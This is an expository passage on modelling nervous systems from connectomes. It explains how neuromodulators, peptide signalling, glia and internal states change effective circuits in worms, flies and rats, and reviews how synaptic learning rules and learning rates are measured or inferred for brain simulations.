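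A chemical's effect depends on the receptor it binds. Some receptors are themselves ion channels, which open within milliseconds of binding and close soon after the chemical leaves. Most neuromodulators act on G-protein-coupled receptors, which activate a protein inside the cell. That protein starts a chain of reactions that can open or close separate ion channels, change transmitter release or switch genes on. This usually takes longer, and the effects can last for minutes or hours. The same chemical can act through both kinds of receptor. In the worm, dopamine opens a chloride channel called LGC-53 and also activates several G-protein-coupled receptors.

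### One connectome, several circuits

Instead of using the single factor $g_i(M)$, a more realistic network equation lets a modulator change each weight and threshold separately. If $c_i$ is the modulator's concentration around neuron $i$, the share of receptors that have bound it is roughly

$$b_i = \frac{c_i}{c_i + K}$$

where $K$ is the concentration at which half of them have. The weight and threshold then become

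$$w_{ij} = w_{ij}^0\,(1 + \alpha_{ij}\, b_i), \qquad \theta_i = \theta_i^0 - \beta_i\, b_i$$

Here $w_{ij}^0$ and $\theta_i^0$ are the values without the modulator. The sizes of its effects are $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$, which are zero where the cells have no receptor for it. Each additional modulator adds its own terms.

Suppose a neuron sends an 8 mV input to each of two neurons, Y and Z, which each fire if their voltage rises by 10 mV. Y has receptors for modulator P, which lowers its threshold by up to 4 mV. Z has receptors for modulator Q, which strengthens the input by up to 50%. When either modulator is present, its concentration is three times $K$, so $b$ is 0.75.

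| Modulators present | Input and threshold of Y | Input and threshold of Z | Which neurons fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 mV, 10 mV | 8 mV, 10 mV | Neither |
| P | 8 mV, 7 mV | 8 mV, 10 mV | Y |
| Q | 8 mV, 10 mV | 11 mV, 10 mV | Z |
| P and Q | 8 mV, 7 mV | 11 mV, 10 mV | Both |

The signal takes a different route in each row, even though the wiring is the same. Ten modulators, each either present or absent, would allow up to 1,024 chemical states, and a simulation with fixed weights and thresholds represents only one of them.

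### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how well wiring predicts signalling, reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms in which every neuron contained a light-sensitive protein that let a laser activate it, and an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium rises in an active cell. Coloured markers helped them identify each neuron.

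The researchers held each worm still but awake. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron, usually for half a second, while a microscope imaged the whole head twice per second. They measured responses for 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The results for many other pairs were too uncertain to classify them as connected or unconnected. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

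These connections include every direct or indirect route between two neurons. To make a fair comparison with the wiring, Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's network and activated the same neurons in it. They took the weights from the connectome, the signs from gene activity, and the time constants from common assumptions. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in real worms, but overall the simulation predicted the size of responses less accurately than simply assigning every pair the average response. Fitting the weights and signs to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor as long as the model could use only connections in the wiring diagram.

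They then repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which cells need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. The mutation blocks much of the signalling by neuropeptides and monoamines but leaves ordinary synapses working. A smaller share of pairs of neurons responded in the mutants, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has few, weak outgoing synapses. Activating it still produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and include single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

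Of all the neuron pairs, 53 reliably showed a response in normal worms and reliably showed none in the mutants. These pairs probably communicate only through chemicals released outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as those of the other pairs, and some took less than a second. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptides may be unusually well suited to the worm because it is so small, which agrees with the diffusion times above.

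Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm more accurately from the atlas's measured responses than from either synapse counts or the wiring-based simulation.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The genetic changes slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 in normal worms. The mutants lack peptide and monoamine release throughout their lives, so some differences may come from abnormal development. The poor match also partly reflects the simulation's assumed values, and *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* revisits the mismatch with a different connectome-constrained model. RID and the 53 pairs are stronger evidence than the overall score because they depend much less on the assumed values.

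Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, also found large differences in the two networks' overall structure. They sorted the head neurons into groups with similar connections, which gave 20 groups for the wiring and six for the measured signals. The two sets of groups overlapped little except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has very few synapses with the rest of the nervous system. The most highly connected neurons also differed, apart from one left-right pair. Some of this divergence is expected, because signals that pass through several synapses can link neurons that the wiring diagram does not connect directly.

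### Maps of possible chemical signals

Activating every neuron is impractical in larger brains. Researchers can instead record which cells release each chemical and which have a receptor for it, then link every sender to every possible receiver.

In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) mapped which of the worm's neurons release and which can detect its four main monoamines (serotonin, dopamine, octopamine and tyramine). They identified the senders from the genes needed to make or package each chemical. For the receivers, they relied mainly on published work with reporters, fluorescent proteins that light up in cells where a chosen receptor gene is active. In this map, 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release a monoamine and 235 can detect one. Of the 1,940 links between them, 96% connect cells with no synapse or gap junction between them.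 Tyramine, for example, comes from a single pair of neurons, and only 7 of the 114 neurons with a tyramine receptor receive a synapse from that pair.

Neuropeptides are harder to map because there are so many. The worm's genome encodes over 300 of them and about 150 known or likely receptors. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor pairings. They kept those in which a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor, leaving 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. RNA measurements from single neurons then showed which cells use each gene.

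Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues next had to decide how far peptides travel. Of 23 receptors that respond to peptides from only one gene, 21 occur in at least one neuron that doesn't touch any neuron releasing those peptides. Unless the receptors in those neurons do nothing, peptides must travel beyond neighbouring cells. The researchers made one map that allows signals only within the same bundle of nerve fibres and another that allows them anywhere within the same region of the body, such as the head.

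| Worm network | Share of possible links present |
|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, same nerve bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 44% |

Only about 5% of the links in the more restricted peptide map coincide with a chemical synapse. The map also connects neurons that look isolated in the wiring diagram. For example, the two CAN neurons, which a worm needs to survive, have no chemical synapses, but they have receptors for peptides that only distant cells release.

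A link in these maps means that a signal is possible. It doesn't show how much of the chemical the sender releases, how much reaches the receiver, whether it excites or inhibits the receiver, or how long the effect lasts. One pair of neuron types, AVD and PQR, has 18 combinations of peptide and receptor, and the map doesn't show their combined effect. The activity of some genes also depends on conditions. For instance, the two ASG neurons make serotonin only when oxygen is low, so Bentley and colleagues left that source of serotonin out of their map.

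The density of the peptide map also makes it a weak check on other experiments. Most of the 53 pairs in the signal atlas have a matching peptide and receptor, as expected if they communicate chemically, but if a third or more of all pairs have a match, many of the 53 would have one by chance. The mutants provide much better evidence that these pairs communicate chemically.

### Why oxytocin neurons burst together

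When rat pups suckle, their mother's oxytocin neurons fire in a rhythm that synaptic wiring alone doesn't explain. These neurons, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, normally fire slowly and independently. During suckling, they all fire an intense burst every few minutes, which sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood. *Beyond lactation*, a review of oxytocin's role in mothers, reports that pressure in the mammary gland rises about ten seconds after each burst. *The interplay between glutamatergic circuits and oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus* describes the original recordings from the 1970s, in which cells fired 30 to 80 spikes per second for two to four seconds, every four to eight minutes.

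*Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (Rossoni, Feng and colleagues, 2008) describes a model that reproduces this rhythm. Its 48 modified integrate-and-fire neurons have no synapses between them and interact only through their dendrites, which lie side by side in 12 bundles. Each neuron has dendrites in two bundles, so activity can spread from one bundle to another. Each neuron also receives its own random synaptic input from outside the network.

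Suckling gradually makes the oxytocin stored in the dendrites available for release. When a neuron happens to fire two spikes less than 50 milliseconds apart, its dendrites release some of this oxytocin into their bundles. The oxytocin lowers the firing threshold of neurons with dendrites in those bundles by up to 25 mV, so they fire faster and release more oxytocin. If the stores are full enough, this feedback spreads through the whole network and produces a burst. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, chemicals that reduce the neurons' incoming synaptic signals by up to 60%. Their effect outlasts the oxytocin's and keeps the neurons quiet after the burst.

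In the terms used earlier, oxytocin changes $\theta_i$. Endocannabinoids act much like a lower weight, although the model does this by making inputs arrive less often.

The model's bursts had 50 to 70 spikes over one to three seconds and came about four minutes apart, close to what happens in rats. This match alone is weak evidence, because Rossoni and colleagues had tuned the parameters to fit spike timing and burst shape. With those parameters fixed, the model also reproduced some stranger effects. Extra excitation stopped the bursts, because frequent small releases kept the oxytocin stores too low. Extra inhibition could start them, just as an injection of the inhibitory transmitter GABA can in a suckled rat. These effects were already known, so they aren't true predictions, but a model with the wrong mechanism would probably have failed to reproduce them. Animal experiments also provide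 direct evidence, since the bursts stop when a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors is injected into the hypothalamus.

Synapses still matter in this account, because the model bursts only within a certain range of synaptic input. The bundles also matter, because they determine which cells affect each other. A matrix of synapse counts leaves the bundles out, though electron-microscope images could show them.

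Rossoni and colleagues relied on about 30 years of experiments on cells whose rhythm was already known. A modeller who had only the wiring and ordinary electrical recordings would have had little reason to measure the oxytocin in the dendrites. The simulated cells would then fire slowly and irregularly, which looks healthy, but would never trigger the release of milk. Similar omissions in less familiar circuits could go unnoticed in an unsupervised run.

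### Glia

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, take up transmitters, regulate the fluid around neurons and respond to many neuromodulators. In lactating rats, they enclose the bundles of dendrites from oxytocin neurons. Rossoni and colleagues cite evidence that oxytocin makes glia change shape in ways that help these dendrites interact. Glia can therefore change which neurons communicate without any change in the synapses.

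Experiments on zebrafish larvae show that glia can control behaviour too. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put larvae in a virtual environment where swimming no longer seemed to move them forward. After tens of seconds, the fish stopped swimming for a while. With each failed attempt, certain neurons released noradrenaline, a monoamine, and calcium built up in glia called radial astrocytes. Artificially activating the glia suppressed swimming, and destroying or silencing cells in the pathway made the fish less likely to stop. The glia were acting as a counter of failed attempts. Without a substitute for this counter, a fish simulated with neurons alone would keep swimming.

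Electron-microscope images show glia, but models built from connectomes generally leave them out. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues also excluded them from the peptide map, although non-neuronal cells send and receive peptide signals. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* considers it an open question whether a faithful emulation needs glia. A simulation of a fish that has to decide when to stop trying seems to need at least their effect, which a modeller might be able to represent with a few slow variables instead of whole cells.

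### Hunger, sleep and other internal states

An animal responds differently to the same stimulus when it is hungry, tired or alarmed. Neuromodulators produce much of this difference. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from across the worm's brain during varied behaviour. The relationship between some neurons' activity and the worm's behaviour changed with the animal's state. Parameters fitted in one state may therefore be wrong in another.

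Hunger changes the first synapses of the fly's smell system. Cory Root and colleagues showed in 2011 that starvation makes certain smell neurons produce more receptors for the peptide sNPF. The peptide then strengthens the neurons' output, and the fly searches for food more actively. When the fly is well fed, insulin keeps the number of receptors low. In the formula, hunger increases $\alpha_{ij}$, the effect of a given amount of peptide, so a simulation that tracked only the peptide's concentration would miss the change.

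Sleep can depend on ion channels as well as synapses. In 2016 Diogo Pimentel and colleagues studied neurons that put flies to sleep when active. Dopamine lowered these neurons' voltage within tens of milliseconds. If the dopamine continued for minutes, the neurons moved more of one potassium channel into their outer membrane, reduced the current through two others, and stopped firing. A modeller who recorded from the same cell before and after this switch would get two different sets of membrane values, both correct. Dopamine can also leave longer-lasting changes, because it acts as a teaching signal at some synapses.

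A simulation needs a way to enter and leave states such as hunger by itself. If a modeller sets the fly to "hungry" and leaves it there, the fly will keep looking for food after it has eaten. The simulation therefore needs a simple model of the body's energy stores and of the signals that carry information about them to the brain.

### What to measure, and what a short run can omit

The list of necessary measurements is long, and the worm maps cover only part of it.

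| Data needed | What exists for the worm |
|---|---|
| Which cells release each substance | Maps based on gene activity, for neurons |
| Amount released, and the firing pattern that releases it | Mostly missing |
| Distance travelled and speed of removal | Assumed |
| Which cells have each receptor | Maps based on gene activity; position on the cell mostly missing |
| Concentration that activates each receptor | Laboratory values for many peptides; some receptors still have no known partner |
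| Effect on weights, thresholds and channels, and its duration | Known for a few cases; the signal atlas gives combined effects |
| Role of glia | Mostly missing |
| Concentrations at the start of a run | Missing |

Fluorescent sensors can measure some of these chemicals in living animals, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of known modulatory signals.

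A modeller can skip some of this work if the simulation only has to run briefly. In a run of length $T$, a quantity that approaches a new level with time constant $\tau$ completes a share $1 - e^{-T/\tau}$ of the change. The time constants in the oxytocin model show how much the run length matters.

| Process in the oxytocin model | Time constant | Completed in 1 second | Completed in 10 minutes |
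|---|---|---|---|
| Fading of oxytocin's effect on the threshold | 1 second | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Clearance of endocannabinoids | 6 seconds | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| Refilling of the available oxytocin stores | 400 seconds | 0.2% | 78% |

A modeller could treat the oxytocin stores as constant in a one-second run, but doing so in a ten-minute run would remove the rhythm. The 2024 fly model could predict feeding responses without modulation, perhaps partly because the responses were too brief for the fly's state to change much.

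Research on the worm gives some support for this. Sunil, Benali and Moutuou (2026), in *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling*, compared the peptide map with the routes that signals could take through the wiring. Sensory and motor neurons involved in quick reactions were prominent among the links found only in the wiring, while neurons involved in feeding and survival, including CAN, were prominent among those found only in the peptide map. But Sunil and colleagues inferred each group's speed from the known functions of its neurons rather than measuring it.

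Measurements show that some chemical signals outside synapses act fast enough to matter even in a short simulation. Some of the worm's arrive in less than a second, and dopamine affects the fly's sleep neurons within tens of milliseconds. Modulators that change slowly still need the right starting values. A one-second simulation of a hungry fly can ignore how hunger develops, but it needs the weights and thresholds of a hungry fly.

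## How connections change: learning rules and learning rates

Many effects of neuromodulators fade within minutes or hours, but learning can change synapses for days or years. A brain scan captures the synapses at one moment, so it shows neither the learning rule nor the learning rate. Suppose a synapse is at 60% of its original strength when it is scanned. One learning event could have weakened it by 40%, or four events could each have removed 12% of the remaining strength. The next event would have a very different effect in the two cases.

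### What a simulation could do with frozen weights

The simplest solution is to set every learning rate to zero. The model could still use the innate reactions and skills stored in its weights. If the weights came from one animal and were accurate enough, it could also use that animal's memories. It could hold new information for a few seconds in ongoing activity or in short-term synaptic depression and facilitation.

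Fixed weights can support more than single reflexes. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained, fixed-weight network of 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord map. Two hand-written rules linked the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls, compared with 18% for a version with shuffled connections.

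However, if this fly were punished at an odour source, it would walk straight back to it. Real flies learn quickly enough for this to matter even in a short run. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, taught flies to avoid an odour in a single one-minute session. The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation but formed almost no new conscious memories. He still learned motor skills, so a simulation without any plasticity would be more impaired than he was.

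For a run of a few seconds, leaving out the learning rule may be safer than using a wrong one, because mistaken activity can't corrupt frozen weights. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* grades models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. A model with frozen weights might pass for seconds but would fail for days and years.

### Four kinds of rule

In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change depends on the time $\Delta t$ from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one:

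$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

$A_+$ and $A_-$ are the learning rates for strengthening and weakening, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set the widths of the time windows. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this curve in cultured hippocampal neurons, repeating each pairing 60 times. The curve later fitted to their data has time constants of about 17 and 34 milliseconds. Over the 60 pairings, the synapse strengthened by about 43% when the sending neuron fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weakened by about 20% when it fired 10 milliseconds after.

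These values may not apply to a living brain. In 2020 Yanis Inglebert and colleagues repeated such pairings in slices of rat hippocampus with calcium near its natural level, and single pairs of spikes no longer changed the synapses. Strengthening returned when the spikes came faster or in bursts. A simulation that used the 1998 curve could therefore change synapses that would stay the same in a real brain.

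Other synapses change only when a third signal, such as dopamine, arrives. Activity in the sending neuron leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, which dopamine converts into a lasting change. *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* uses a simple version:

$$\Delta w = -\alpha\, e(t)\, R(t), \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -\frac{e}{\tau_e}$$

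Here $R$ is the dopamine signal, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $e$ is a trace that each spike in the sending neuron sets to 1. Dopamine that arrives 10 seconds after the last spike has 14% of its full effect if the time window $\tau_e$ is 5 seconds, and 37% if it is 10 seconds. An error in the time window can therefore look just like an error in the learning rate.

In the hippocampus, a single event can be enough. Many neurons there fire only when the animal is in a particular place. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues showed that one long burst in a mouse's neuron could give it a new preferred place, by strengthening inputs that were active seconds before or after the burst. This is behavioural-timescale plasticity, and a simple form is

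$$\Delta w = \eta\,(w_{\max} - w)\,K(\Delta t)$$

where $K$ fades with a time constant of about 1.3 seconds for inputs before the burst and 0.7 seconds for inputs after it. In 2021 Aaron Milstein and colleagues found that the same event can weaken synapses that are already strong, so a full rule needs a second, negative term that grows with the current weight.

Homeostatic scaling works against all these changes. It multiplies all of a neuron's excitatory inputs by the same factor to bring its firing rate $r_i$ back to a target:

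$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = h\, w_{ij}\left(1 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

Gina Turrigiano and colleagues showed this in 1998 by blocking inhibition in cultures of rat cortex. Firing rates jumped at first, but over two days the neurons' excitatory responses shrank and firing returned almost to normal.

| Rule | Values needed | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Spike timing | Two learning rates, two time constants, and how nearby pairs of spikes combine | Tens of milliseconds |
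| Gated by dopamine | Learning rate, trace duration, and how far the dopamine spreads | Seconds to about a minute |
| Behavioural timescale | Learning rate, two time constants, maximum weight, and what triggers the burst | Seconds |
| Homeostatic scaling | Target firing rate and speed of adjustment | Hours to days |

Every learning rule also needs upper and lower bounds on the weight, a rate of decay and a rule for consolidation, the process that makes some changes last. One common approach gives each synapse a fast weight that fades and a slow weight that follows it:

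$$\frac{dw_{\text{slow}}}{dt} = c\,(w_{\text{fast}} - w_{\text{slow}})$$

The consolidation rate $c$ is zero most of the time and rises only under certain conditions, such as repeated training. The modeller has to identify those conditions.

### A learning rate that is twice too high

Some errors in the learning rate do little harm. Suppose a synapse starts at 1 mV and strengthens by a fraction $\eta$ at each event. Homeostasis of strength $h$ pulls it back towards 1 mV, so after each event

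$$w_{n+1} = w_n\,\big[1 + \eta - h\,(w_n - 1)\big]$$

with $w$ in millivolts. The correct $\eta$ is 1%, but the modeller uses 2%. Each cell in the table gives the correct weight first and the model's weight second.

| Limit on the weight | After 10 events | After 100 events | After 300 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 and 1.22 | 2.70 and 7.24 | 19.8 and 380 |
| Ceiling of 3 mV | 1.10 and 1.22 | 2.70 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
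| Strong homeostasis ($h$ = 0.1) | 1.07 and 1.14 | 1.10 and 1.20 | 1.10 and 1.20 |
| Weak homeostasis ($h$ = 0.002) | 1.10 and 1.22 | 2.4 and 5.2 | 5.3 and 10.9 |

Without a limit on the weights, the error keeps growing. The model's weight is 10% too high after ten events and 19 times the correct value after 300. A ceiling limits the error because both weights end at 3 mV, although the model's weight gets there after 56 events instead of 111. But a ceiling also erases information, because every busy synapse ends up equally strong.

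With homeostasis, the weight settles at $1 + \eta/h$ mV. With strong homeostasis, the model's weight is only 9% too high. The final weight depends only on the ratio of $\eta$ to $h$, so the error would cancel if the modeller had also doubled $h$.

Homeostasis this strong is probably unrealistic, because scaling takes hours or days in experiments, while learning can take seconds. Friedemann Zenke and Wulfram Gerstner reviewed this mismatch in 2017 and concluded that homeostasis as slow as experiments have measured can't by itself keep existing models of learning networks stable. Real brains presumably have faster safeguards, and a simulation would need those too.

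Homeostasis can also hide a learning error by returning a neuron's total input to normal while leaving its memory too strong. Suppose a neuron has two inputs of 1 mV, and learning should raise one of them to 1.5 mV but raises it to 2 mV. Scaling then brings the total back to 2 mV, leaving the inputs at 1.33 and 0.67 mV instead of the correct 1.20 and 0.80 mV.

### The mushroom body, the best-understood case

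When a fly smells something, 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells in its mushroom body respond. These cells excite output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. If punishment activates dopamine neurons at the same time, the active Kenyon cells' synapses onto the approach neurons weaken, and the fly starts to avoid the odour.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added this rule to a whole-brain fly model much like the one from 2024. Only 18,674 connections could change, and each pairing of odour and punishment changed them by

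$$\Delta w = -\eta\, e\, d\, w_0$$

where $e$ is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, $d$ is the average firing rate of 12 dopamine neurons and $w_0$ is the original weight. After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to other odours changed little. With learning switched off, the response to the paired odour barely moved. The model could then learn a second odour about 85% as well as an untrained one could, and it kept 88% of the first memory.

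Asis chose the learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per Hz², to weaken the synapses partly, rather than not at all or down to their floor of 10%. The value was not measured in a fly, and Asis did not test the effect of other values. With a Kenyon cell firing at 50 Hz and the dopamine neurons at 100 Hz, 30 pairings would remove about 64% of the weight, allowing for the model's slow recovery. At twice the rate, the synapse would reach the floor after 20 pairings, so the simulated fly would learn faster than it should, though its final behaviour might look the same.

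Longer tests can expose a wrong rule more easily than a wrong rate. With the rule that only weakens synapses, a fly in a simulated body got stuck after one cycle of learning and unlearning. Asis then used a rule that also strengthens a synapse when dopamine arrives before the odour, and the fly completed all four cycles.

Even a correct learning rule stores the wrong memories if upstream neurons respond incorrectly. In Asis's model, any two odours at first activated almost the same cells in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. Asis changed 44 neurons there from excitatory to inhibitory and then multiplied the input to the Kenyon cells by eight. Multiplying it by six instead roughly halved what the model learned. In Minnick and colleagues' unadjusted network, each odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, and training on one odour weakened the response to another just as much as the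 response to the trained one. Learning became specific to the trained odour only after they cut the output of one class of antennal-lobe neurons to 15% of its original strength.

### How much of the fly's rule is known

The mushroom body has 15 compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons, and learning rules differ between compartments. Aso and Rubin used light to activate chosen dopamine neurons while flies smelled an odour. In the γ1pedc compartment, one session produced a strong memory, but even after ten sessions with rests between them, no memory remained four days later. In α3, one session had almost no effect, but ten produced a memory that lasted at least four days. A single learning rate and decay rate for the whole mushroom body would therefore be wrong for most compartments.

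The effect of dopamine also depends on its timing. In γ1pedc, flies learned to avoid an odour if dopamine neurons became active within about 30 seconds of its start. If the neurons were active 20 to 60 seconds before the odour, the flies learned to approach it. Activating the neurons again without odour a few minutes after training almost abolished the learned avoidance.

The larval rule given earlier can't reproduce that last effect, because without an odour the trace $e$ is zero and nothing changes. *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body* proposes a rule that can:

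$$\Delta W = \delta\,(k + W - w_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $k$ is the Kenyon cell's activity, $\delta$ is the dopamine signal and $w_{\text{rest}}$ is 1. If $\delta$ is −0.5 and the odour is present ($k = 1$), the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. If the same dopamine signal then arrives without the odour ($k = 0$), the weight rises to 0.75. Both rules would pass a test that only paired an odour with punishment.

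The most thorough attempt to fit the rule to recordings is *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, by Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024). They imaged spikes in more than 500 flies during training and fitted a model of three compartments to 86 measurements of firing rates. Learned changes initially faded with a time constant of about 30 minutes in the γ compartment and 100 minutes in the two α compartments, then faded much more slowly. At the initial rates, about 14% of the change would remain after an hour in the γ compartment and 55% in the α compartments.

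Their model also explains one form of consolidation. Early learning in γ1 weakens a signal that normally inhibits the dopamine neurons of the α compartments. Those neurons can then respond to the odour and build a longer-lasting memory. The model predicted that lasting changes in α3 would be largest with about six minutes between training stimuli, and new recordings confirmed that six minutes worked better than one or fifteen. This is strong evidence for the model because the data used to fit it did not include those intervals. However, the model covers only punishment and leaves out changes that dopamine causes without Kenyon cell activity, such as the erasure that Aso and Rubin observed.

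Much less is certain at the level of single synapses. Davidson, Kaushik and Hige (2023), in *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons*, imaged the transmitter-releasing swellings on Kenyon cell axons. After they paired an odour with dopamine, total transmitter release fell. Calcium responses fell in swellings that had responded strongly and rose in those that had responded weakly, even on the same axon. A learning rule that uses one firing rate for the whole Kenyon cell can't produce this pattern.

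Some of the change also happens in the receiving cell. *Postsynaptic plasticity of cholinergic synapses* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced input from the Kenyon cells with puffs of acetylcholine. They could still change an output neuron's response by activating it together with dopamine neurons. Aso, Ray and colleagues (2019) showed in *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter in a subset of dopaminergic neurons* that some dopamine neurons also release nitric oxide, another teaching signal, which acts more slowly than dopamine and shortens memories.

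For the best-studied compartments, researchers know where learning happens, its usual direction and roughly how fast it fades. The available learning rates describe whole compartments, so a modeller has to assume that they apply to each synapse.

### Working backwards from activity and behaviour

Instead of measuring each synapse, researchers can try to infer the rule from its effects. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) reviews methods that use neural activity, behaviour or both. A method that Yash Mehta and colleagues published in 2024 starts with a flexible formula such as

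$$\Delta w = \sum_{a,b,c} \theta_{abc}\; x^a R^b w^c$$

where $x$ is the sending neuron's activity, $R$ is reward and each $\theta_{abc}$ is an unknown coefficient. If each power runs from 0 to 2, there are 27 coefficients. A computer simulates learning with one set of coefficients, compares the result with the animal's choices or recorded activity, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference.

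Mehta and colleagues recovered known learning rules from simulated data. When they applied the same method to flies choosing between odours for a reward, the best rule included active forgetting. This agrees with direct experiments described in the review *Forgetting Unwanted Memories*, in which one set of dopamine neurons in flies helped to form memories and another helped to erase them.

Behaviour alone can't determine the learning rate, however. Suppose the probability of choosing an odour depends on $\beta w$, where $w$ is the synaptic weight and $\beta$ is how strongly it affects the choice. A model that learns twice as fast but has half the $\beta$ makes the same choices. Recording the neurons can separate the learning rate from $\beta$, but a change in an output neuron's activity isn't a direct measure of change in its synapses. According to *Associative learning drives longitudinally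 graded presynaptic plasticity of neurotransmitter release*, changes on both sides of the synapse and in inhibition from other neurons all seem to contribute to the change in activity.

*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) tested which measurements are most useful for identifying a network's learning rule. The researchers trained many artificial networks with different rules, then trained classifiers to recognise the rule from measurements of each network. When the data were noisy or covered only some of the units, the classifiers were more reliable using activity recorded throughout training than using synaptic strengths. This is encouraging, since activity is easier to record, but the classifiers only had to choose from a short list of known rules.

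Real brains may have many learning rules that aren't on such a list. In 2025 William Wright and colleagues imaged single synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a task. On the upper dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours. On the lower dendrites, strengthening depended more on the cell's own spikes. One rule per pair of cell types couldn't capture this difference, so the simulation would also need data on where each synapse is on the cell.

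Also in 2025, Basile Confavreux and colleagues used an automated search to find thousands of combinations of learning rules that kept a simulated spiking network's activity realistic. Realistic activity is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right rules. Data collected during learning would narrow the options much more.

### Changes over hours and days

Some learning depends on quantities that a short recording would miss. An animal that falls ill hours after eating an unfamiliar food will later avoid that food (*Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*). In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum studied how rats connect a taste with an illness that comes hours later. They found that a new taste leaves a strong trace that lasts about three hours and a weaker one that lasts up to eight. In the insular cortex, which processes taste, the strong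 trace depends on chemical changes to proteins, including glutamate receptors.

A model with eligibility traces of a few seconds could never learn such an aversion. A modeller who characterised these neurons from ten-minute recordings would also get confusing results, because the effect of the same nausea signal would depend on what the rat had eaten that morning.

Lasting memories usually need new proteins as well, so the cell has to switch genes on. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* (Khalaf and Gräff, 2016) reviews evidence that chemical marks on DNA and its packaging help control these genes. *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues, 2017) found that a rise in energy use in the mushroom body was both necessary and sufficient for flies to form long-term memories. In the consolidation equation,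 this would make $c$ depend on the cell's metabolism.

Synapses also appear and disappear. In 2015 Alessio Attardo and colleagues estimated that spines in the mouse hippocampus last one to two weeks on average. If the average is ten days and losses are random, 99.6% of spines survive an hour, 90% survive a day and 5% survive a month. A mouse simulation could ignore rewiring if it covered an hour, but not if it covered a month. To include rewiring, the modeller would need rates of growth and loss and a rule for choosing new partners. The connectome helps with that rule because it shows which axons and dendrites are close enough to connect.

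*Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference* (2015) argues that some of this constant change is part of the learning rule. In this theory, weights keep wandering among many settings that work about equally well. If so, a simulation doesn't have to reproduce each random change, but it needs the right amount of randomness and the forces that keep the weights within a working range.

### Memory outside synapses

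All of this assumes that memories are stored mainly in synapses. Some of the best experimental support for this view comes from a 2014 study in which Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear the activation of certain inputs to the amygdala. Weakening the synapses of those inputs with light pulses removed the fear response, and strengthening them again brought it back.

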